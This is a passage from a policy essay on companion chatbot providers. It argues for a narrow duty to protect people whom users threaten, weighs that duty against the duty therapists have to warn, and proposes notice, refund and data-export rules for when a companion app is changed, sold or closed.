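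Therapists also have training that a chatbot's provider may lack. Even with that training, they predict violence imperfectly, and the court required them only to meet the ordinary standard of their profession. Reviewers of companion chats have no comparable standard yet. A provider could hire clinicians, and it has less excuse not to if its app offers characters that pose as therapists.

Therapists promise confidentiality because patients may stop talking if they expect to be exposed, and the resulting harm may be large. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states over time and estimated that mandatory duties to warn increased homicides by 5%, possibly because patients avoided treatment or therapists avoided treating them. This is only one study, and the effects of different state laws are hard to separate. Users of companion chatbots generally have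 no legal privilege like a patient's, but they may confide just as much, and they can easily switch to an app that doesn't review conversations.

False alarms are the biggest weakness in the analogy with therapists. A therapist worries about a few patients among dozens, but a classifier is likely to be wrong about most of the users it flags. A duty to warn someone after each flag would therefore harm many innocent people.

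A narrower duty seems justified. When trained staff have concluded, or clearly should have concluded, that a user has made a serious threat against an identifiable person, the provider should have to take reasonable steps to protect that person. OpenAI's report about the Florida man who threatened his former girlfriend would meet this test. Chail's message naming the Queen probably would have too, if anyone had reviewed it. The account that OpenAI banned before the Tumbler Ridge killings might not, because staff found no credible and imminent plan. The duty would therefore miss some attackers, but a lower threshold would bring more false reports.

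### Changing or closing a companion

Users cannot expect a company to run a companion forever, but a provider that has encouraged them to become attached can still end or change it carefully. Users grieved when Replika removed explicit roleplay in 2023, so providers can now foresee that sudden changes may cause harm. Fraser and colleagues say that providers have made major changes abruptly, and call for them to introduce restrictions gradually and with adequate notice.

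When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, it said in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would close the app if no suitable buyer appeared. It said users could download their data or delete their accounts, and that it intended to give subscribers advance notice of changes to paid features. These statements are better than none, but the company did not guarantee that notice or set a minimum notice period for a shutdown.

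A reasonable minimum would be several weeks' notice, a refund for unused subscription time, and a copy of both the chats and the character's description. With the description, a user might be able to recreate something like the character elsewhere. The provider should also keep crisis support running until the last day. It could skip the notice period for an urgent danger, such as a character that encourages suicide, but should still explain what it has done.

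A sale calls for more, because the app may continue under an owner the user never chose. Before the deal closes, the seller could ask each adult user whether to transfer or delete their account. Many would ignore the message, so the seller would need a default. Deleting their accounts would destroy companions that some of them love. For users who don't reply, keeping their chats sealed until they next log in and agree to the transfer would protect both their privacy and their companions.

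All this costs money, and a failing company has little. A regulator could require companion apps above a certain size to set aside enough to operate for a final month or two. At Character.AI's reported losses, each month would cost $8 million to $9 million, though an app that had stopped accepting new users could presumably run more cheaply.
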